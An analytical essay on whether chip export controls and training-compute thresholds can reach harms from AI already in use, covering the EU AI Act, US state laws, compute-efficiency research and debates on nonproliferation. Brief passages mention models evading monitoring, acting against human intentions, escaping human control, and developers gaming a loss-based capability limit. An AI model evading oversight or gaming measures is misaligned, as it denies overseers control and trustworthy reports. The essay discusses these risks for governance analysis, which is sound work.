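# Whether controls on chips and frontier training reach harms from AI already in use

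## What chip and training controls act on, and what is already in use

Governments can try to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) early or late in the life of a system. Upstream controls apply before a model reaches its users, through rules on specialised chips, the data centers that hold them, and the very large computations that produce frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Later controls apply to products and particular uses of them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that put duties on the developers of very large models. Over the same years, AI spread into search engines, translation, recruitment and credit scoring, and some developers published models that anyone can download. Upstream controls can reach harms from that AI only if a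 link still exists between the harm and the chip or training run.

### From chip to harm

Take an imagined language model, a system that produces text and computer code, and suppose that somebody eventually uses it for fraud.

Developing the model starts with ordering chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described how few companies are involved in supplying them. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-center AI processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines (which print the circuits) that only the Dutch company ASML builds. At this step, the sellers can intervene, and so can a few governments, by refusing an export license.

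The chips go into data centers. A cluster that Amazon announced in 2023 had 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Most developers rent such clusters, so the owner, often Amazon, Microsoft or Google, can check who the customer is, report a very large job to a regulator, or end the customer's access.

The developer trains the model on the rented chips by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The developer can test the model partway through and stop the run. A regulator can demand notice of the run and the results of safety tests. The run produces a file of weights, which the developer can guard or publish, unless a thief or an insider steals or leaks it first.

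If the developer keeps the weights and offers a hosted model, users send requests over the internet to machines run by the developer or a cloud company. The operator can filter requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer no longer sees what happens to that copy.

Another company then builds the model into an application, such as a writing assistant for sales teams. That company can refuse certain requests, an app store can remove the product, and a regulator can ban a whole type of product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. The newest prohibition, in effect from December 2026, covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

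Our fraudster uses the writing assistant to write thousands of personal messages that seem to come from a bank. Email providers can still filter the messages, the real bank can hold a suspicious payment, and the police can prosecute, all without knowing which model wrote the text.

Acting upstream is appealing in practice because the number of people who could act grows at nearly every step, from a few chip companies, through some tens of organisations that develop frontier models, to countless businesses and users. The drawback is that upstream controls are far removed from the harm. ASML cannot know that a machine it ships will contribute, years later, to a forged bank message, and a rule that limited chips strictly enough to prevent that message would also limit a great deal of harmless work.

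### Why governments reach for compute

Sastry and colleagues think four properties of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, make it a better point of control than data, algorithms or talent.

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in an industrial building with heavy power and cooling. The paper cites an estimate that only around 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it, and two customers cannot use the same processing time. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each performs. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, running through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

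The same paper describes limits to these properties. A satellite image of a data center does not show whether the machines inside are doing AI work, let alone which model they are running. A determined government could put a cluster underground, at extra cost. US export rules also left out consumer chips, such as those for gaming, and these chips keep getting more powerful.

Unlike chips, model weights can be copied almost for free, and the original holder still has them. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, but a trained model "low" on detectability and quantifiability and "medium" on excludability. They cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm. Once some people have an idea or a file, keeping it from others depends on law and secrecy, which both work poorly across borders.

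The trained model gets one "high" rating, for concentration of supply, presumably because few organisations can produce a frontier model. That rating fits unreleased models, but once a model's weights are public, anyone with a copy can supply it to others.

Sastry and colleagues argue for controls on chips and training because rules on deployment alone would fail against the most severe risks. Nobody can find every computer on which a model is running, they argue, and one small deployment can do damage far beyond its size, for instance if a model helps to design a pathogen and the design then circulates. This argument is persuasive for models that do not exist yet, but the difficulty of finding copies weakens the case for compute controls on existing models, since a regulator who cannot find the copies cannot control them through compute either. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote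 that compute governance will be less effective for small deployments, especially where the weights are readily available.

### Limits on chips and duties on training runs

Upstream controls come in two kinds. Chip controls limit who can get compute, regardless of what the buyer intends to do with it. Training-compute thresholds let developers buy chips and train models freely, but attach legal duties to any model trained with more than a set number of operations.

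The most ambitious chip control so far was the US government's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, 18 allied countries kept almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries each received an allocation equal to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips, to last through 2027. CSIS calculated that this was equivalent to about 22,000 of the newer B200 chips, so the cap would leave a country further behind as chips improved. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in 2025, including its control on exports of unpublished model weights. Controls aimed at China remained, and since November 2026 they have also required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

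Chip controls affect AI in use as well as training, because models need chips to answer requests. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that running trained models, known as inference, made up 90% of the division's machine-learning workload. But that total covers enormous numbers of users. A single copy of a model needs far fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen for a frontier model of early 2024.

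The leading example of a training-compute threshold is in the EU's AI Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider may argue that the model nonetheless falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission may designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact match theirs. Providers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must:

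- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse.

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its provider from these duties. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) rarely uses close to that much.

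Training therefore triggers the duties, but several of them continue after release. Incident reporting, for example, covers what a model does once people are using it. A threshold can therefore reach AI already in use in a way that a chip quota cannot, at least where the provider still runs the model. The duties also apply to models that were on the EU market before August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, adds that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act.

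The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU regime only since August 2, 2026. It can now demand to evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission is adding 38 people to its AI Office for this work (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). The office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It is too early to say whether any of this has changed how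 a company builds or runs a model.

The United States has no federal equivalent. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Some states have filled part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its category of "large frontier developers" covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, a definition that New York has since copied, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*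 (2026). California does not set a safety standard that a model must meet before release, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). In September 2026 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on "kill switches".

The governor of New York signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and puts the heaviest duties on large developers, who must also publish and follow a safety framework, according to Davis Polk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a frontier law. Federal legislation could override all three laws. A House draft described in Roll Call's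 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would suspend state AI laws for three years. A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would also override state laws, but it would give the federal government the power to block a release, which California's law does not provide.

A compute threshold is useful only to the extent that training compute tracks danger, and that link is weakening. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to moving it. Some of this drift was predictable. Sastry and colleagues found that the training compute of notable models had doubled about every six months, and at that pace it rises tenfold, from 10^25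 to 10^26, in about twenty months. A fixed threshold therefore comes to cover models well behind the frontier, which may be a nuisance or a benefit for regulators, depending on whether those models are still dangerous.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the threshold regimes it surveys in the EU, the United States and Britain attaches any obligation to the amount of compute spent on inference. Yet a developer can make up for a smaller training run by letting the model reason longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses this extra inference. The second model would fall below every general threshold mentioned here.

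### Three forms of AI in use

AI already in use comes in three forms, and upstream controls touch each of them differently.

Most people encounter AI through applications, meaning software that does a particular job using a model. The Commission's examples of high-risk applications include tools that sort job applicants' CVs, score exams or decide on loans. The EU regulates these separately from the training threshold, but the rules are delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, lists December 2027 as the start date for the main high-risk rules and August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as machinery or medical devices. The EU can already fine the developer of a very large model for failing to assess its risks, but it can't apply its high-risk rules to a CV-sorting tool for another year.

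Hosted models are the second form. People use them directly as chatbots, and other companies' software sends requests to them through an application programming interface (API). Because the weights stay with the developer or a cloud company, every request passes through machines that an identifiable party controls. Of the forms in use, hosted models therefore come closest to keeping the chain from chip to use intact.

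Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A company can run the model on its own servers, and a hobbyist can run it on a home computer if it is small enough. A cloud company can also host it for customers who never download it. The cloud company can cut off those customers, but not people who have their own copies. An application may use an open-weight or a closed model, and users often cannot tell which. In EU law, "placing on the market" covers APIs, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications.

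The difference between a new model and a tool that people already rely on is an example of a dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that when a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entangled with the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

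Different parts of AI are at different points on that path. A firm that has rebuilt its recruitment around a CV-sorting tool is a late case, and so is a file of weights on thousands of private computers. Chips and frontier training are in some respects still early. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, developers have to buy or rent them in bulk for their next large training run, and regulators can set conditions on models that nobody has trained yet. Parts of the technology may therefore remain steerable after many of its uses have settled. How much this helps depends on which harms require new chips or another training run, and which can be done with what people already have.

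## The case that control of the frontier still governs the largest risks

Developers replace their models quickly. OpenAI alone released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 between May 2024 and April 2025. The company behind our fraudster's writing assistant could switch to a newer model by changing a few lines of code, and would usually have commercial reasons to. People who favour control of the frontier start from this turnover. If developers have yet to train most of the models in use three years from now, a government that sets conditions on the next few training runs also sets conditions on much of the AI people will use by then.

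Supporters of frontier controls make a claim about the largest risks, such as a model that helps a small group make a dangerous pathogen or attack a power grid, or a model that escapes human control. They can accept that old copies will remain and that nobody needs a new model to forge a bank message. If the largest risks require abilities that today's models lack, those abilities will probably appear first in a very large training run at one of a few companies. That company will also decide whether to publish the weights, so a rule that binds it before release can affect every later copy.

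### Leaders and followers as training gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the few companies at the frontier may stay ahead even though training costs fall every year.

In their account, investment becomes performance in two steps. A developer invests *i* dollars, and the price of hardware determines how many operations that buys. The quality of the algorithms then determines how much performance the developer gets from those operations. If *f_h* is the first conversion and *f_a* the second, performance is *p = f_a(f_h(i))*. Performance is directly measurable, for example as how well a model predicts text. A capability is a task the model can do in the world, such as solving a coding problem, and it may emerge abruptly while performance rises smoothly.

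Training an AI model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, because chips deliver more computing power per dollar and better algorithms need less of it. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training one standard image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

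Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. Under the access effect, a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. Under the performance effect, a fixed budget buys more performance each year, which also helps the actors with the largest budgets.

Suppose that a dangerous capability, X, appears once performance passes a certain level, and that initially nobody can afford to train a model that reaches it. As efficiency improves, a large AI company can train one first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By the time the medium-sized company has X, the large one has trained better models and may have found a more dangerous capability, Y. The large company therefore sees each danger before the others do, and it can use its better models to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws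 that weaker models could later exploit.

Suppose the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls threefold a year. After four years it has fallen 81-fold, so a model that cost $1 billion to train at the start costs about $12 million. A developer still spending $1 billion gets 81 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as it did at the start.

Threefold is on the cautious side. The chip and image-recognition rates above multiply to about 3.6 a year. For language models, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a yearly factor of 2.8 for algorithms and 1.4 for hardware, or about 3.9 together. Small differences in the yearly rate add up over four years:

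| Yearly fall in cost | Source of the rate | Later cost of a $1 billion model | Effective compute that $1 billion then buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 times | Illustration | $12 million | 81 times as much |
| 3.6 times | Pilz and colleagues | $6 million | 161 times as much |
| 3.9 times | Gundlach and colleagues | $4 million | 236 times as much |

The newest estimate behind these rates dates from 2024, so the present rate could be quite different.

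Capability grows much more slowly than effective compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving a model's error rate on a benchmark takes roughly 90 times the training compute. The $1 billion model at the end of the four years, with 81 times the effective compute of the $12 million one, would therefore make about half as many errors. Much of the disagreement about the frontier is over how much that difference matters, which depends on the task.

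Pilz and colleagues first assume, for simplicity, that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Letting spending grow helps the leaders. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the leader in our example doubled its spending every two years, it would have 324 times its original effective compute instead of 81 times.

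The second assumption also understates the leaders' advantage, because they now keep many algorithmic advances secret. Some advances also help small developers little even when they know about them, according to Josephson (2025) in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Josephson's team tested several techniques on a small version of the language model GPT-2. Three that help at any size together had the same effect as using about 3.5 times the compute. Techniques that help mostly at large scale, above all the transformer design behind today's language models, can have the effect of 10 to 50 times the compute. The developer with $12 million may therefore miss part of the average improvement. But Josephson also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under export controls, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while a large Meta model took 30.8 million on better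 chips. He expects hardware controls to slow progress, but probably not to stop it.

The third assumption is a problem for the frontier view. If a leader publishes its weights, or a thief takes them, nobody else has to pay for training, so others need neither the $12 million nor the four-year wait for the price to fall that far.

Some dangerous models also take little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They worry that similar biological design tools could help someone develop a weapon. Training thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would not cover such a tool.

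In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others can reproduce a new capability a "critical period". Governments could use it to get warnings from the leading companies and prepare defences, and in some cases could lengthen it by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. Heim and Pilz think oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

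### Denying dangerous AI to malicious actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It aims to keep AI's most dangerous abilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, and not only to gain a head start. The strategy treats rival great powers separately, relying on the threat of sabotage to deter any of them from a bid for dominance. For rogue actors it proposes nonproliferation, which has three parts.

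Under compute security, governments would treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the recipient, buyers would report every resale or relocation, and inspectors would compare declared inventories with what is on site. A chip can calculate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring signal delays, and it could shut down if someone moved it to a forbidden country. It could also require regular authorisation to keep working, or connect only to approved chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect inspectors to find undeclared data centres easily from satellite images. That seems optimistic, because Sastry and colleagues thought such images reveal little about what is inside.

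In the second part, information security, the authors aim to protect model weights and research ideas from well-resourced terrorist groups and from insiders. They call protection against a superpower "implausible", since it could take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign researchers on whom US companies depend. Public release worries them more than theft by a rival state, because it also gives terrorists the weights and nobody can reverse it. They suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models as good as expert virologists.

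The next measures, which the paper calls AI security, are safeguards on models that the public can use. Developers can train a model to refuse requests that would help terrorists, screen its inputs and outputs, and build in "circuit breakers" that interrupt it when its internal processing starts to involve weapons. They can also check who their customers are.

These measures depend on one another. Safeguards work only while the developer controls the weights, since anyone with a copy can remove them, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If the weights get out, chip controls are the remaining obstacle, and they help only to the extent that running the model takes chips that whoever has the weights can't get. For a model that is already public, it is too late to secure the weights, the second part of the plan, and safeguards, the third part, offer little.

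The case for compute security rests heavily on a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and benchmark performance. This is good evidence that whoever controls the most compute can build the most capable models, but weaker evidence about the ability to do one particular dangerous thing, which takes less compute every year. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, chip controls reduce the number of operations that a rogue actor can obtain but don't affect the algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, reducing a group's compute by a factor of ten delays it by about two years. That delay could be very valuable, but it is temporary, which is roughly why Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, considers nonproliferation the wrong aim for misuse.

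### Proposals to limit capability directly

A compute threshold is a stand-in for what a model can do. In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI proposed limiting capability more directly. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, was the first to do so. On November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They support building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people.

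The essay proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people, and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Downes (2026) quotes both principles in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people's own abilities grow. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so the argument does not depend on AI being hostile.

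Downes thinks movable limits amount to no limits. That seems too harsh, since a company that stopped at a threshold until it could show adequate safeguards would be making a serious sacrifice. But a movable limit is only as strict as the test for moving it, and in Pachocki's version each lab would adopt the limits for itself.

Pachocki suggests perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means, roughly, that the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, the prediction error that remains after the first and largest stage of training. Lower is better for both. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

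Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He also raised three objections, which a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes along with the figures.

Kaplan first objects that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite capability measure that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

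He also thinks a developer could game the measure at almost no cost by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong.

The remaining objection is that a limit covering only pretraining gives companies an incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and they will. Kaplan thinks this stage carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

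Others would go back to counting compute, but count it by purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest for safety research and some other work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let companies relabel capabilities work as something else. Such a rule would cover reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining loss leaves out. Outsiders would also need to be able to see how a company divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of this, with the company's own figures, and says that independent evaluators will monitor it.

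These limits are in tension with the argument from critical periods. A limit that holds would keep more dangerous capabilities from appearing, giving everyone longer to prepare for them. But it would hold back only the developers who have reached it. Training would keep getting cheaper for those below, so they would catch up, and the leaders would lose some of the advantage that was supposed to help them build defences. Pilz and colleagues describe the same effect when a technology reaches a natural ceiling. Being ahead stopped mattering much, for example, once the best systems could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy.

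### Whether the lead lasts

Gundlach and colleagues think diminishing returns will have a similar effect even if no limit is imposed. They compare a leader, whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year, with the developer of a "meek" model, whose budget stays the same every year. Both start with $1,000 and benefit from better chips and algorithms. The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

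The leader's advantage in compute therefore grows without end, but each extra multiple of compute removes less of the remaining error. Gundlach and colleagues use a scaling law, an empirical formula in which the reducible part of a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.155. If that part is 1 for both models at the start, the gap between them after *t* years is:

gap = 3.9^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*)

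The first term is the meek model's remaining error and the second is the leader's. The gap between them starts at zero, grows to about 0.24 after a little over three years, then shrinks as both errors approach zero. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even enormous differences in spending will eventually have little effect on capability. They think restricting total compute may not keep frontier abilities from becoming ubiquitous, and that regulators may need other targets, such as data, algorithms and research breakthroughs.

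But the gap can take a long time to shrink. With the same figures, it is still about 0.10 after ten years and just over 0.01 after twenty. Gundlach and colleagues themselves describe a "governance window" in which large organisations are well ahead, regulators can aim at a few targets, and trusted developers can design safety procedures before everyone has similar models. That is close to what Pilz and colleagues recommend, so the two groups disagree less about policy for the next several years than their papers' titles suggest.

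The evidence is mixed on whether cheaper and smaller models are catching up with the best ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (pieces of text) had been quickly catching up with the best models overall. When they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. Open-weight developers have often matched expensive closed models within a year, though this finding depends partly on how one measures a match.

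Kaplan's figures also suggest that two models can converge in loss while one remains clearly better, since GPT-4o and o1 can have nearly the same loss and differ by 15.5 points in measured capability. Gundlach and colleagues admit they are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning, because a model trained that way can learn things it never would from predicting human text.

A year later, Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes Lynch and Thompson, revised the argument, showing that whether the gap between leader and follower closes depends on the measure. If the measure has an upper bound, as an exam score does, the gap must eventually close, because both approach the same maximum. If it has no upper bound, the gap closes only if the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Otherwise some lead always remains, and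 it may keep growing.

The same ability can fall on either side of this line. If a hacking task has many steps and a model must get every one right, a model that fails at 1% of steps can complete about 69 in a row before its chance of success drops to half. One that fails at 0.5% can complete about 139. On a test of single steps, the models would score 99% and 99.5%, a difference hardly anyone would notice. But the second model can carry out an attack twice as long, and each further halving of its error rate doubles that length again.

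Fogelson and colleagues conclude that when more ability is always worth having, chip controls can keep a rival behind for as long as they restrict its compute. When a certain level of ability is enough, the controls only delay the rival.

### When a small lead is enough

Many dangerous abilities look like the second case. Fogelson and colleagues' examples include automating a phishing campaign, reproducing a software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps towards a weapon. Once a model can do such a thing reliably, a better model adds little to the harm, and cheap models will eventually be able to do it too. The meek models argument seems right about this, and it weakens the claim that controlling the frontier keeps dangerous abilities scarce.

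Defenders of frontier control can answer that somebody is usually trying to stop an attacker, and in a direct contest a small advantage can decide the outcome. Pilz and colleagues point to algorithmic trading, where being slightly faster than the competition can be worth a great deal. In chess, extra computing power no longer matters against people, because a cheap phone can now beat any human champion, but it can still matter against another chess program, at least until both approach perfect play.

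Computer security may work like the contest between programs. If defenders have this year's best model and attackers have last year's, the defenders can search the same software first and fix what they find. They can also run more copies, which helps even when both sides' models are equally good. Fogelson and colleagues leave room for a lasting lead here because there is no obvious limit to how many targets an attack can hit, how fast it can move or how well it can adapt to the defence. This is the best reason to think that frontier control matters even for harms that older models can cause. Even if it doesn't take away the attacker's model, it can affect the defences the attacker faces.

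Biology is a harder case for this reply. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Defenders also have to make the treatment and get it to people, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Where attackers have that kind of advantage, staying ahead is a poor substitute for preventing the ability from spreading. Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch for such abilities early and have ways ready to restrict their spread.

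## The case that dangerous capabilities spread anyway

As an ability that attackers want gets cheaper each year, a government trying to restrict it has to track more people. Some critics of the frontier view conclude that governments should put most of their effort into making attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. They disagree about upstream controls in the meantime. Helen Toner would use them to gain some time. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think that relying on them would leave society worse prepared.

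### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) in reply to the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. She accepts most of their premises, agreeing that AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must prevent access indefinitely.

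She argues this by distinguishing two kinds of policy aim. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most capable at the time, as when a government wants to know how quickly companies are approaching human-level AI. A regulator with this aim can keep watching the few developers with the largest data centers. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Reaching that level may be extremely expensive at first, but the cost then falls quickly (the access effect), so the regulator has to monitor ever smaller developers.

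Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made much the same distinction in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They warned that rules aimed at an absolute level of capability would affect a growing number of small actors, perhaps eventually individual citizens. Rules aimed at relative capability might stay feasible for longer.

To show why the nuclear comparison misleads, Toner imagines a world in which a small nuclear weapon requires less and less uranium, at lower and lower levels of enrichment. At first, inspectors can track large stocks of uranium and the advanced plants that enrich it. Eventually they have to scrutinise anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year the inspections become more invasive and less effective. Toner thinks AI develops this way, unlike nuclear technology.

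AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input as easy to control as enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and better algorithms can partly make up for missing hardware. Sastry and colleagues rated compute highly excludable, meaning that users can be denied access to it, but that rating does not cover copies of a trained model.

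Toner writes that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Cheaper training alone cannot explain this. If the cost falls by two-thirds a year, somebody with eight chips would have to wait between eight and nine years to do a training run that once needed 100,000. For an ability to spread in two years, somebody else usually has to pay for the training and publish the weights, or train a small model on a large one's outputs (distillation). A government that could stop both would have more time than Toner suggests, but it would need every country with a capable developer to cooperate.

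### Using the time before an ability spreads

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. It resembles the critical period that Heim and Pilz describe, but it can start earlier, as soon as people can clearly see the ability coming.

The buffer between foreseeing a dangerous ability and its appearance in open-weight models can be lengthened by foreseeing the ability earlier or by delaying those models. Suppose evaluators can foresee a hacking ability six months before a frontier model has it, and open-weight models match that model six months after it appears. The buffer is then a year. Delaying the open-weight models by three months would add three months, but foreseeing the ability three months earlier would add as much without restricting anyone. Early warning is especially valuable when open-weight models lag the frontier by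 only a short time. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability.

Toner proposes using the buffer to help operators of power grids and similar systems rework their security, and to get the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have equivalents. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these as sketches because she is not an expert in either field. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for one ability, helping novices create known biological threats, because OpenAI had reported that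 its models were close to having it.

Toner supports limited delay on these terms. She values the current practice of companies keeping their newest models private, with comparable open-weight models arriving months or years later. She also partly accepts the argument that defenders with the best models can protect against attackers with older ones. But she treats this as one of many ways to use the delay, and several of the others do not involve AI.

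Her argument does not apply to frontier training, which currently requires clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Export controls cannot stop somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce the number of actors able to build clusters that large. She also sees some promise in using chip-level security features to verify agreements between the United States and China, but is pessimistic about using them against terrorists.

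Toner also makes an exception for the danger that AI systems escape human control. Societies have often adapted to technologies that gave criminals and terrorists better tools, but they have no experience of machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work. She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation worry about losing control at least as much as about terrorists, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. When she presses them, they often turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two, protection against Chinese theft and a head start for defenders, which is close to what she wants.

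### The objection to a single chokepoint

Kapoor and Narayanan make a broader objection in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them that AI is affecting jobs slowly, but thinks its cyber and biological risks justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their reasons for expecting slow economic change do not apply to attackers, who, unlike companies, don't have to reorganise their work before they benefit much from AI. Their case therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares.

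They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, meaning it restricts people because of harms the government expects, without evidence that those harms have occurred. It restricts people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product somebody else misuses. And it bypasses normal government processes, for example through an emergency declaration. A measure can count without all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

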